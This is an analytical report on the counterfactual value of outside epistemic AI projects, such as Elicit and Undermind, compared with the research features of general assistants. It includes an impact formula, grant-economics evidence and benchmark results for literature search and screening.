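# What safety-motivated epistemic AI projects add when frontier AI companies build similar tools

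## The projects, the products and the question of what outside work adds

Epistemic AI is a loose name for AI tools meant to help people form accurate beliefs, such as research assistants that find and summarize scientific papers, forecasters that put probabilities on future events, and fact-checkers that test claims. Some of these tools come from nonprofits, grant-funded teams and mission-driven companies, which this report calls outside projects. Others come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) now do many of the same jobs for far more people. Anyone about to fund or build another research assistant therefore has to ask what people would lack without it.

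Some of the money and effort behind outside projects comes from people worried about advanced AI. *Project ideas* (2024), a list of proposals from the research organization Forethought, argues that because very few people want a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from what its makers intended, to seize power, the most likely cause of such a takeover is that somebody underestimated a real risk. Excellent analysis that decision-makers trust would make that mistake rarer. AI might also become dangerous before it becomes much help in thinking about the danger, which is a reason to develop the helpful uses sooner. Philanthropic funders have paid for a number of projects on roughly these grounds, though many people build such tools for more ordinary reasons.

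### What such a tool consists of

An epistemic tool has a model, a scaffold, data, an interface and some trust from its users. An outside project normally controls the scaffold, the interface and part of the data, and rents the model.

The model, the trained network that reads and writes the text, is the most expensive component. Training a leading one costs far more than a nonprofit can spend, so the project uses a model that someone else trained. Its software usually sends text to a frontier developer's model through an API, a paid interface for other organizations' programs, and gets text back. The project can instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission for each use.

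The scaffold is the software around the model, including prompts, search, fixed steps and checks. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes a typical loop, in which the system forms queries, reads the results, looks for gaps and searches again. A scaffold can be a whole product. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for scientists, runs on existing Claude models. At the launch, Anthropic presented scattered tools as a bigger obstacle to research than any lack of model intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic launches "AI workbench" for scientists using Claude*.

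Outside projects do much of their engineering at this level. Forethought also prefers such work on safety grounds, because getting more use out of abilities a model already has seems less risky than giving it new ones. But the work a scaffold does can also be trained into the model. According to *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model behind ChatGPT's deep research feature to plan a search, backtrack and cite specific passages. A small team would more likely write those steps as code around a model it can't retrain.

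Better data can help a search tool, but it doesn't always outweigh a better search method. *Lost in the AI Search Maze?* (Tay, 2026), a guide for users of Singapore Management University's library, compares two academic search engines that do nearly the same job, Consensus and Undermind. Consensus has agreements with publishers including Wiley and Sage, so it can search the full text of many paywalled articles. Undermind has no such agreements and works from open-access papers, plus titles and abstracts for the rest. It may therefore miss a result that appears only deep inside a paywalled article, however good its model. Still, in Tay's informal tests, Undermind clearly did better at finding the right papers for some queries.

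How easily a user can catch a mistake depends on the interface. Tay notes that software can guarantee that every cited paper exists, but not that the AI has described the paper correctly. Consensus deals with this by showing the underlying passage when the user hovers over a citation and opening the full paper at that passage.

A project can also reach people through a general assistant instead of its own interface. It does this with a connector, which lets the assistant call an outside tool or database, often using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In April 2026, Scite, a service that classifies how later papers cite earlier ones, got a connector that makes its data available in Anthropic's assistant, Claude. According to Library Learning Space (2026), subscribers can use it to search more than 250 million scientific articles without leaving the conversation.

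Forethought argues that reputations take a long time to build, and that whoever fills a niche first may keep a semi-permanent advantage over later arrivals. To earn trust, an outside project can publish its methods and track record and point to its independence from the companies whose models it rents, but it only partly controls whether users believe it, or whether they should.

### Who builds them

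The outside projects come from several kinds of organizations and individuals, none of whom train frontier models. Ought, a nonprofit, built tools for researchers, and the literature assistant Elicit began there. Full Fact is a British charity that checks public claims and makes software for other fact-checkers. A grantee may be a university group or one person with a year's funding. Some of the companies, including Elicit and the forecasting platform Metaculus, are public benefit corporations, an American legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic is one too, so this legal form doesn't distinguish outside organizations from frontier companies.

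Commercial search companies such as Consensus and Undermind compete for many of the same users, so any assessment of what a nonprofit adds has to include them among the alternatives, along with the general assistants.

Helping people find things out is one of dozens of uses for a frontier developer's product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September and October 2026 cover slide decks, credit scores and a way to try on clothes using a selfie, alongside new models and agents. The developer already has the model, the interface and the audience, so it can add a research feature for people who came for something else and would never have looked for a specialist tool.

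### What the general assistants offer now

The features below were available or rolling out in 2026. Most of the descriptions come from the developers, so they show that a feature exists and who can use it, but are weaker evidence of how well it works.

For research and literature review:

- December 2024: Google launched Deep Research in Gemini, and offers it in 150 countries and more than 45 languages. The current table of plans from Google lists it beside the Gemini 4 models.
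- February 2025, with a large update in February 2026: ChatGPT's deep research spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and writes a report with citations. Since the update, OpenAI lets users connect it to any app or MCP source, confine it to websites they trust, and interrupt it to change course.
- April 2025: Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) introduced Research, which runs a series of searches across the web and the user's own documents. Only paying subscribers can use it, according to Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*.
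- April 2026: Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, announced two research agents that other companies' software can call through Google's API. The agents search the web, uploaded files and MCP sources, and a developer can switch the web off and search only private material. An outside project can now rent a good part of the scaffold along with the model.
- May 2026: Kohli and Matias, in *Gemini for Science*, presented Literature Insights, which searches papers and sets out their findings in tables for side-by-side comparison, and Hypothesis Generation, which proposes and debates research ideas. The second uses Co-Scientist, a system of several cooperating agents that Google DeepMind (2026) described on 19 May. Access has opened slowly. For Hypothesis Generation, researchers fill in an interest form with no guarantee of a place, as Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*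 warns.
- June 2026: Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) opened a test version to paying subscribers. It draws on more than 60 scientific databases, and a separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. An early user, the neuroscientist Jérôme Lecoq, built a pipeline on it that has produced about ten long review articles. One such review could previously take Lecoq's team as much as two years.
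- October 2026: OpenAI gave GPT-6 Pro the ability to run several agents in parallel on parts of one task. It also began taking applications from life-science labs at US universities for up to 30 free ChatGPT seats each, for up to a year.

The forecasting features are more limited and mostly pass on other people's forecasts. In November 2025 Google announced that Google Finance would carry probabilities from Kalshi and Polymarket, two markets where people bet on future events. In July 2026 ChatGPT began showing Kalshi's odds for World Cup matches. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* gives the example of France at roughly 60 percent to beat Spain in the semifinal. The integration appeared to cover only that tournament, according to DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results*. Users can also ask any assistant for its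 own probability on any subject, but that differs from a market price, and its accuracy is a separate question.

Several features are called verification, but they do different jobs. The Gemini app checks where a media file came from by looking for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google puts into the output of its own AI tools, and by reading Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's history. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini now lets users verify AI-generated video content* dates the video version to 18 December 2025, and Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* now covers audio as well. A missing watermark proves little, because another company's AI may have made the file. A genuine photograph can also have a false caption.

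Readers need evidence to check a claim, and Gemini can show links to sources beside an answer, though not every response has them, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. OpenAI's stated aims for elections, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, are to provide reliable information about voting and results and to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. A reader who wants to check a particular politician's statistic will probably just ask the chatbot.

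### Ten thousand users

Suppose an outside project runs a literature tool with 10,000 regular users. The tool's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it, which the user count doesn't measure.

If all 10,000 users were at Tay's university, most would be searching with something else within hours of losing the new tool. Everyone there already has Gemini Deep Research through the institution, and students can register for Consensus. Google Scholar Labs, which searches Google's index of scholarly work and explains why each paper might be relevant, is free to anyone.

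Now suppose the 10,000 users are doctors who need results buried in the full text of paywalled studies, and only this project has a license to search them. Without it, they would spend weeks reading or, more likely, never find the results, so the same user count would reflect a large benefit from the project.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between, with users who would have found the main papers anyway, but a few hours later and with more errors. Tay suspects that assistants searching the open web are more prone to invent sources than academic search tools are, so part of a specialist tool's value may be in preventing errors, which is hard to measure. A specialist tool could even leave a student knowing less if they like it enough to drop conventional databases too early. Tay advises people who must not miss papers to keep using databases such as Scopus until they have tested whether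 they can do without them.

The fallback depends as much on the date as on the user. In early 2023 it was keyword search and chatbots that often made up references, while by late 2026 it is everything in the list above. Calculating what the tool adds would require estimating the fallback for each group of users and making new estimates every year or so.

The possible answers have names, and more than one can be true of the same project.

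A *speed-up* is how much sooner a project makes a tool available than it would otherwise have been. If a nonprofit releases a tool that compares papers in tables two years before a frontier developer does, the speed-up is two years. For people motivated by safety, the value of those two years depends largely on whether they fall before or after the decisions these people care about.

*Substitution* is the part of a project's work that others would have done, or that others stop doing because the project exists. If the nonprofit had closed, a startup might have served most of the same researchers within months. A university team might also shelve its own tool because a well-funded one is already running. The abandoned tool is a loss that won't appear in the project's own statistics.

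A *lasting difference* is something that remains after general assistants have caught up, such as a public dataset or an institution that people trust partly because it doesn't sell a model. The threat to it is *obsolescence*, the loss of a tool's advantage because general models or assistants now do the same job as well. A tool that is obsolete by 2026 may still have been worth a lot in 2023.

The last possibility is *influence on larger products*. A developer copies a project's design or adopts its test, and the change reaches people who have never heard of the project. Forethought's list of goals includes pushing AI companies to make their models cite sources, check their own statements and stay ideologically neutral. It adds that merely publishing evaluations of how well existing models do these things could slightly improve the companies' incentives. Influence is hard to establish, though,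 because a developer that adds citations a year after a nonprofit did may have been working on them all along.

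## How to calculate what a project adds when others are building too

A funder comparing proposals needs some way to put speed-up, substitution and obsolescence into one estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, supplies most of the geometry. Ord draws the value humanity achieves over time as a curve, and measures the value of changing humanity's course as the area between the original curve and the altered one. Ord has the whole future of the species in mind, but the method works as well for a literature tool over twelve months. One curve shows how well the tool's users do with the project, another how well they would have done without it, and the area between the curves is the gain. Two adjustments remain, for the dates on which the gain matters most and for the part of it that others would have supplied:

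A = (1 − d) × ∫ [q1(t) − q0(t)] v(t) dt

- *A* is what the project adds.
- *q1(t)* is the quality users get at time *t* with the project, and *q0(t)* is the quality they would get at the same time without it. Any unit will do (hours saved, false citations avoided), as long as both use the same one.
- *v(t)* is how much a unit of quality matters at that time. An hour saved for a minister's adviser the week before a decision may be worth more than an hour saved the week after.
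- The integral sign, ∫, with *dt* at the end, means adding up the weighted difference over every moment from the launch onwards.
- *d* is the share lost to substitution. It runs from 0, if nobody else would have done any of the work, to 1, if others would have done all of it.

A pure speed-up moves the same benefit curve to an earlier date. If a tool saves its users 50,000 hours a month and a project makes it available four months sooner, the project adds 200,000 hours, before accounting for substitution.

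The hardest term to estimate is q0, because nobody observes it. In practice, evaluators use the quality of the best general assistant instead. That leaves out any startup or university team that would have done similar work if the project had never existed, so d corrects for the omission. An evaluator who already includes such a team in q0 should leave it out of d to avoid counting it twice.

Ord also says this kind of sum requires that each benefit has a date and that it makes sense to add benefits from different dates. Hours saved mostly meet this condition, but the benefit of a review that a committee needs in full by Friday doesn't, since half a review on Friday may be worth nothing.

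### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tool has 10,000 users and saves each of them 5 hours a month more than a general assistant does, or 50,000 hours a month in total at launch. As the assistants improve, this advantage shrinks evenly to zero over 12 months. Every hour counts the same, so v is 1 throughout. The total gain is the area of a triangle 50,000 hours a month high and 12 months long, which is 300,000 hours. If d is 0.4, 180,000 of those hours remain. The project costs $3 million, or about $17 for each hour it adds.

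If the assistants catch up in 3 months instead, with the same users, tool and budget, the triangle's area is 75,000 hours. After substitution, 45,000 hours remain, at a cost of about $67 each.

| Months until assistants catch up | Hours before substitution | Cost per added hour if d = 0.4 | Cost per added hour if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75,000 | $67 | $200 |
| 6 | 150,000 | $33 | $100 |
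| 12 | 300,000 | $17 | $50 |
| 24 | 600,000 | $8 | $25 |

With d at 0.4, the cost per hour is $200 divided by the number of months the advantage lasts. A funder who values a researcher's hour at $40 therefore breaks even at five months, but has to commit the money before anyone knows whether the advantage will last three months or twelve.

A funder can estimate d from the date when another team would have released an equally good tool. Suppose that would certainly have happened three months after launch. The project then deserves credit only for the first three months, which are the tallest part of the triangle and hold 131,250 of the 300,000 hours, so d, the share others would have done, is about 0.56. A rival arriving after roughly four and a half months gives the 0.4 in the example. To estimate the date, a funder can look at who applied for the same grant or has raised money for the same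 idea.

### When the help is needed

Suppose a decision that the funder especially cares about falls in the twelfth month, and each hour saved in that month counts as ten. By then the advantage has shrunk to an average of about 12 minutes per user over the month, so the tenfold weight raises the total from 300,000 to only 318,750 weighted hours. If the decision falls in the first month, the same weight raises the total to 731,250.

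A critical period therefore strengthens the case for a tool only if the tool is still ahead when the period comes. A project aiming at a known date should launch shortly before it, or plan to pay for rebuilding the tool on newer models until then. But most of the dates that matter for AI aren't known.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an article on AI applications that could lower the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, gives another reason to care about short speed-ups. A small one might reverse the order in which two capabilities arrive, so that a protective tool exists before the danger it protects against. Ord makes the related point in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that speeding up everything at once may also bring forward humanity's end, so it may be better to advance some kinds of progress relative to others.

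In the formula, a reversal of this kind is one tall spike in v(t), and a speed-up captures that value only if the time it adds includes the spike. If the crucial date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the two years around a tool's normal arrival, bringing the tool forward by one month has about a 4 percent chance of covering it. That chance could still be worth a great deal if the stakes are high enough, but this is a much weaker claim than saying that a month matters.

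### Whether others will fill the gap anyway

Forethought suggests that a project might speed up the arrival of an application by perhaps only a few weeks or months if the application is obviously profitable or in fashion. The speed-up might be many months or even years for applications that the market rewards poorly or that are harder to imagine. The article offers these estimates as judgments and gives no measured cases. Research features in general assistants fit the low end, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched one between December 2024 and April 2025.

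*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) considers the case against the article's proposal and describes three ways other people's work could greatly reduce what a project adds. The market may have already filled most of the good opportunities, so the project's advantage is small from the start. Companies may also drop work that a philanthropist is now paying for, which raises d. And later automation may make the project's work trivially easy to copy, which ends the advantage sooner.

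Vaintrob disputed the claim that few gaps are left, arguing in a podcast interview that models can often do a job months before anyone has built a usable product for it. Vaintrob cited the startup boom of early 2025, when 80 to 90 percent of the latest group at the startup incubator Y Combinator were AI companies, and such companies reportedly went from $1 million to $30 million about five times as fast as others. This growth shows that customers were waiting for AI products, but it also attracts founders, so the gaps it reveals will probably be filled soon. The evidence also comes from products people pay for, where Forethought itself expects speed-ups to be shortest.

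A later article, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026), is more relevant because it covers the right kind of tool. It reports that a number of epistemic tools could already be very useful with existing models and that nobody had built them. This is still the opinion of people who want the tools built, but it was published a year after the boom that was supposed to fill the gaps.

On market adjustment, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that companies may need a year or two to react. Whether that delay preserves the value a project adds depends on how fast the general assistants improve. In the worked example, a rival that would have taken a year to appear doesn't reduce the project's gain, because the assistants have caught up by then anyway. If the assistants needed four years, the gain would be much larger, but the same rival would remove more than half of it. The two threats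 therefore partly overlap, and an estimate that counts both in full is too pessimistic. The displaced company will also probably build something else, which may or may not be worth much.

Their other reply is to choose work that the market rewards poorly. This lowers d, but it tends to lower the number of users too, and sometimes a tool goes unbuilt because hardly anyone wants it. Take a tool that saves 500 officials 5 hours each a month, with an advantage that fades over three years and a d of only 0.1. It adds 40,500 hours. At the same cost of $3 million, that is about $74 an hour, worse than the mass-market tool whose advantage lasted three months. The case for funding it therefore depends on a high v, meaning that these officials' decisions matter far more than an ordinary user's. That may well be true, but the funder should have to say which decisions and why. Vaintrob also worries several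 times in the interview that people won't adopt such tools, and officials who never use the tool add nothing to q1.

How easily others can copy a tool looks like a more serious concern now than it did in March 2025. According to a 2026 newsletter post by Robinson, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve, up from 50 percent the previous fall. Google Research's *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI can quickly produce mistakes and messy code if people don't manage it. Even so, a scaffold that took a small team a year to write in 2023 probably gives its builders only a short lead over competitors.

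Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that projects can pick work that will be slower to automate, such as work involving human input or experiments that run at the speed of biology. In a 2026 article, Forethought agrees with them about what will be scarce. It argues that once AI does much of the research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong tools quickly, so the scarce things will be the computing budget, users' trust, and a way to check whether a tool's answers are true. This preserves the general argument for outside projects but weakens the case for existing ones, most of which put their engineering into scaffolds. If computing budgets are scarce, whoever has the most computing power also has an advantage, and that is seldom a nonprofit.

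A project can also add value by demonstrating that an application is worth building, which leads companies to build it too. If this works, the general assistants improve because of the project, and the gap between them and the project's tool closes. An evaluator who uses today's assistants as q0 would then wrongly conclude that the project added nothing. The true q0 is what the assistants would have been like without the demonstration. Establishing that requires evidence about how the companies made their decisions, which a comparison of products can't provide.

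### Work that stops mattering when the technology changes

Besides swamping, where somebody else does the same job, a project faces the threat that the job disappears. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of automated translation, where deep learning made earlier generations of tools obsolete. Work on those tools may have been excellent, and it lost its use without any competitor needing to copy it. A small team today faces the same threat if it builds prompts and checks to correct a weakness of one model and the next model doesn't have that weakness.

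They recommend aiming at the near future, which is easier to predict, and favoring general work, such as high-quality datasets, over improvements that depend on a particular model. These recommendations can conflict. A scaffold for the current model can help people within weeks but may be useless in a year. A dataset is more likely to stay useful, but it won't help anyone until somebody uses it, which may happen after the period the project was aiming at.

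Forethought also argues that a temporary improvement can be worth making if it comes during a critical period. Vaintrob imagines a boost that helps only from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Because AI is improving so fast, a tool that arrives a month early might be much more capable than what people would otherwise have had that month.

This argument has some merit, but while faster progress may raise the value of each month's lead, it also shortens the time before general models catch up. If an hour of help becomes twice as valuable but the advantage lasts half as long, the total stays the same. The argument works better for a project that keeps rebuilding its tool. A team that adapts its tool to every new model within weeks, while others take months, regains its lead with each release. But the cost must then include every year of rebuilding, whereas the $3 million in the example paid for only one lead,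 which then shrank.

Compounding could make a short advantage last longer. A better forecasting tool might produce useful data sooner or help automate forecasting research, which would bring forward the systems that later replace it. In the formula, q1 would stay above q0 even after the original tool had become useless. The mechanism is plausible, but Vaintrob's examples are hypothetical. A funder could at least ask whether the project will publish its data in a form others can use, since data that disappears with the tool can't do much to improve later ones.

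### Costs and credit outside the formula

Even if A is positive, the project's money might do more good elsewhere. In the example, the same $3 million would buy 10,000 people a $25-a-month subscription to an existing tool for a year. If that saved each of them more than an hour and a half a month compared with what they would use anyway, the subscriptions would save more than the project's 180,000 hours.

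It is harder to estimate the value of what a project's staff would otherwise have done than of what its money would have funded. A capable engineer at a nonprofit might otherwise have worked on something more useful, or on making frontier models more powerful, in which case some funders would count hiring them as a benefit. Forethought proposed in 2025 that around 30 percent of the people working on existential risk should focus on accelerating helpful AI applications, and thought that more than half might reasonably do so later. If many people follow that advice, they will give up a large amount of other work.

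A project's hours can also be counted twice when it has more than one funder. Suppose two funders each give $1.5 million and the project would have collapsed if either had withdrawn. Each can truthfully say that its grant made the difference between 180,000 hours and none, at about $8 an hour, but the two claims add up to 360,000 hours, twice the actual total. The individual figure is right for deciding on one grant if the other money is already certain. Judging the whole effort afterwards requires dividing credit for the hours between the funders and whoever made the data and the model.

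The worked example also stops at month 12, when the tool's advantage reaches zero, but users may keep using the tool after that. If all 10,000 stay while the general assistant would save each of them an hour a month more than the tool does, together they lose 10,000 hours every month. After two and a half years, they have lost as much time as the tool ever saved them. Forethought describes a worse version, called trust lock-in, in which a mediocre tool wins trust before better ones exist and then keeps it partly by recommending itself over its rivals. An outside project could cause this as easily as a company could. Forethought notes, though, that some tool will be first anyway, so the fair comparison is with whichever tool would have won instead. If careful people hold back for fear of lock-in, someone less careful may build the tool that users come to trust.

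Finally, the tool could do harm by speeding up AI development as a whole. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect this effect to be very small for applications far from core AI research, such as negotiation tools. They accept that automating research in one field may help automate it in others, and say that people who consider any resulting acceleration harmful should count it as a downside. A literature assistant popular with AI researchers might cause such acceleration.

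### What research grants did to private innovation

Nobody has measured d for epistemic AI with a good experiment, but economists have measured something like it for research grants. A grant might cause new work, or it might pay for work that private money would have funded anyway. Simply comparing applicants who won grants with those who didn't can't show which happened, because the winners may have been better to begin with.

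Sabrina Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014) gets around this using the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR). Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many would win. A separate office then set the number of winners, which averaged 1.7. Firms just above the cutoff should therefore resemble firms just below it in everything except the money, so Howell compared the two groups, using applications from 1995 onwards. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

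A first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent. So out of every 19 grant winners that attracted investors, about 10 would have done so without the grant. A program that counted all 19 as its successes would claim roughly twice what it caused. Epistemic AI projects that report their users or later investment have the same problem, except that they don't know how much of it would have happened anyway.

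*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019) also reports that first-stage grants increased firms' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250 percent, employment by 19 percent and revenue by 15 percent. Howell attributes these effects to the prototypes the money paid for. The officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat a grant as a mark of quality. For example, the wave-power company Oscilla Power won a grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from investors that November, which its chief executive credited partly to the proof-of-concept work. Santoleri et al. applied the same design to a European scheme and also found that funding helped firms and that a quality stamp without money did not.

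The second-stage grants were larger, worth up to $1 million, but did much less. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a 2022 summary of this research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that their only measurable effect was a small one on patents. Almost 40 percent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and many of those had already found venture capital. Among larger firms that won many awards, the grants appeared to displace private investment. This evidence favors small early grants to new epistemic AI teams over large renewals for established ones, though the second-stage comparison is weaker than the first-stage one.

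The results also depend on the program and period. An earlier study by Scott Wallsten, using SBIR data from the mid-1980s, found that the program crowded out private funding. Howell measured outcomes for applicants, so the findings don't show whether the venture capital winners raised would otherwise have gone to energy firms outside the program.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2018) addresses that wider question for medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores grant applications and funds them in order until the budget runs out. Which applications near the cutoff get funded is close to random, and in some years a research area gets more of its borderline applications funded than expected. The paper uses these windfalls to estimate how extra public money affects the total number of private patents in related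 areas, including those that never cite NIH-funded work. If public money had displaced private work one for one, that total would not have changed.

The number of patents rose by 2.7 for every additional $10 million. The estimate has a standard error of about 1.4, so the data are only just consistent with no effect. A less strictly controlled comparison gave a much more precise estimate of 3.2 patents. Patents also aren't treatments, and private firms might file more of them even while spending less. The least expected finding was that half the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so studies that looked only within the same disease had missed about half the effect. An evaluator who looks only at a literature tool's own users could also miss part of its effect.

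Neither setting included anything like a frontier developer, which improves a cheap substitute every few months and gives it to people who didn't ask for it. Investors couldn't tell whether the energy firms' technology worked, and a prototype solved that problem. A prototype of a research assistant may attract investors too, but it doesn't slow the improvement of general assistants. The grant studies are therefore better evidence about whether outside money gets extra work done than about how long that work stays useful.

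They also raise a question about what d should count. According to NBER's summary of another study, by Howell and several colleagues, researchers at 22 US universities whose federal funding fell became twice as likely to be named as inventors on patents, but they published less and were only about half as likely to found a high-tech startup. Part of the explanation was that private funders had replaced federal ones, and private funders have reasons to keep the results for themselves. A simple count would record the federal money as largely replaced and miss that the research had become less open. An evaluator who sets d by the amount of work done will miss the same kind of loss when a company takes over a nonprofit's work.

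## How general assistants take over literature search and review

Outside projects had working literature tools before general assistants did, and testers have since measured both. The results vary so much between steps of the work that a single figure for q0, the quality users would get without the project, would be misleading.

A full literature tool has six parts. Its index holds records or full texts of papers. Search picks candidates from the index, screening discards those that don't fit the question, and data extraction copies facts, such as the number of participants, from the remaining papers into a table. Synthesis turns the results into prose. An audit trail records every search and exclusion so that others can check or repeat the work. A student exploring a new topic needs perhaps half of these parts. A systematic review, which tries to find and weigh every study on a question,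 needs all six, and missing a few studies can change its conclusion.

### Search and access to papers

A better model improves search without anyone building anything special, because it is better at writing queries, judging relevance and deciding when to search again. The benchmark *ScholarQuest* (2026) tested searches on computer science topics. The best system that searched repeatedly found 31 percent of the relevant papers in its first 100 results, compared with 21 percent for the best single search. But more searching didn't always produce better results.

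Such low numbers aren't unusual. In *TaxoBench* (2026), which measures the share of expert-cited papers that an agent finds, OpenAI's o3 came first with 21 percent. The best of three newer agents reached 25 percent in a retest, mainly because the newer agents listed more papers. Part of the problem is using human citations as the standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to judge the papers that human authors cite. The model rated only 51 percent of them as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 percent for the best automated rankings. A language model may favor what other software picks, but the result is believable because people cite papers for many reasons besides relevance.

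Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues got around this in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) by choosing a literature whose full extent they knew. A human team had already found 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Five general tools then searched for the same articles in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42, ChatGPT's deep research 40, Gemini's 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 15 and Claude's web version 7. Together they found 57. The search was unusually hard because most of the articles mention the phrase only in passing, but no tool found more than 12 of the 18 articles that deal with the plume substantially.

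The team also ran the two coding agents with and without a login to the University of Manchester's library, keeping the prompt and models the same. With the login, Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79.

The obstacles were ordinary limits on access and search. Web of Science, a large database of papers, requires a subscription. It searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, so it returned 11 results for the search phrase, while Google Scholar returned 183. The publisher Wiley offers the older articles of one journal only as scanned images. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so without the login Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, although all 11 are free to read. The site accepted Codex's requests, and Codex found 8.

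Getting past these obstacles takes a license, a better index or a publisher's permission. An outside project can supply these, but a university can too, by giving its researchers a login. Al Kalbani and colleagues didn't test any specialist search tools, so their results don't show how much of the missing literature Elicit or Undermind would have found.

Estimates of the recall of Elicit's search range from 38 to 95 percent. The high figure, an average, comes from *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a study by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues for the ISPOR Europe 2026 conference on health economics. Four of its authors work at Elicit and four at Pfizer. They entered the titles of 888 reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous medical reviews, into Elicit and checked the results for the 7,532 studies those reviews had included.

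The low figure comes from an independent study, *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*. Elicit found an average of 37.9 percent of the studies included in four systematic reviews, while the original searches had found 93.5 percent. However, 39.6 percent of Elicit's results were relevant, compared with 7.6 percent for the original searches, and Elicit found a few studies that the original searches had missed. The study draws conclusions only about Elicit as it was at the time.

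In July 2026, Elicit tested its search again, on 5,486 questions written by biomedical experts. The search found 60 percent of the experts' papers in its first 50 results and 71 percent in its first 200. That beat five other academic search systems, the best of which found 47 percent in its first 50. Elicit's lead over Consensus was only two percentage points in the first 10 results and five in the first 20.

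These figures conflict less than they appear to, because Elicit's search has changed over time, recall rises with the number of results counted, and the title of a finished Cochrane review is an unusually precise query. The 95 percent figure is probably fair for medical questions as well defined as those, but a researcher with a vague question in another field should expect less. None of the three tests included a general assistant.

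*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026), an independent cardiology study, compared a general assistant with specialized search tools. It gave ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and the medical database PubMed the same prompts on four topics. Three specialists rated every reference without knowing which tool had supplied it. ChatGPT-5 had the highest share of relevant articles, 90 percent, and the largest overlap with the references the experts considered most important, 60 percent. Scite was lowest on both measures, with 20 and 10 percent.

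The test was small, covering four topics in one medical specialty. ChatGPT-5 invented citations when prompted for long lists on emerging topics, and its references overlapped only 42 percent with those of systematic reviews done by people. So the test supports using a general assistant to find the main papers in cardiology, which is easier than finding all of them.

### Screening and data extraction

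General models can read an abstract and apply a set of criteria to it, but their worst mistakes tend to come from misinterpreting the criteria. At the same ISPOR conference, Devani and Fox's *Evaluating ChatGPT and Claude for AI-Assisted Title/Abstract Screening* reported how GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened 992 references on cardiovascular disease. Human reviewers had included 98 of them. ChatGPT missed 84 of those 98 on its first pass, 80 of them because it classified studies based on patient registries or databases as not being studies of humans.

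After three rounds of rewriting the instructions, which took about six hours of researchers' time, ChatGPT missed only 6 relevant references but let through 575 irrelevant ones. Claude missed 12 relevant references on its first pass and none on its last, when it let through 312 irrelevant ones. (The published abstract puts Claude's recall at 100 percent "throughout", which doesn't fit the 12 misses.) Newer models may well avoid the registry mistake, but a reviewer would still have to check for other mistakes.

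In March 2025, Elicit found much the same weakness in its own product. The product had wrongly excluded some relevant papers, half of them because it had generated bad criteria. A specialist company can test and correct criteria once for many customers, whereas each user of a general assistant has to repeat that work.

In the Cochrane study, Tang and colleagues report that Elicit kept 96.9 percent of relevant abstracts and rejected 92.5 percent of irrelevant ones. In Devani and Fox's set, Claude had rejected about 65 percent of the irrelevant references by the third round. The gap suggests that Elicit's tuning helps, but the two studies used different papers and criteria, so they can't show which tool is better. A fair comparison would run both tools on the same abstracts and count the hours people spent setting them up.

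Elicit advertises the Cochrane results as coming from 994 reviews, but the results for abstract screening come from only 108 of them, those for full-text screening from 74 and those for data extraction from 28. If each step worked as well on a new review as it did on these, search would find 95 percent of the relevant studies, abstract screening would keep 96.9 percent of those, and full-text screening would keep 99.5 percent of what remained. About 8 in every 100 relevant studies would be lost before extraction began. With the 38 percent search recall from the independent study, more than 60 would be lost, even if the later steps missed nothing.

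A stronger model seems to help most directly with data extraction. Elicit reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and wrote reports with fewer hallucinations. A company that builds on another developer's models can pass such an improvement on to its customers, but users of that developer's general assistant get it too.

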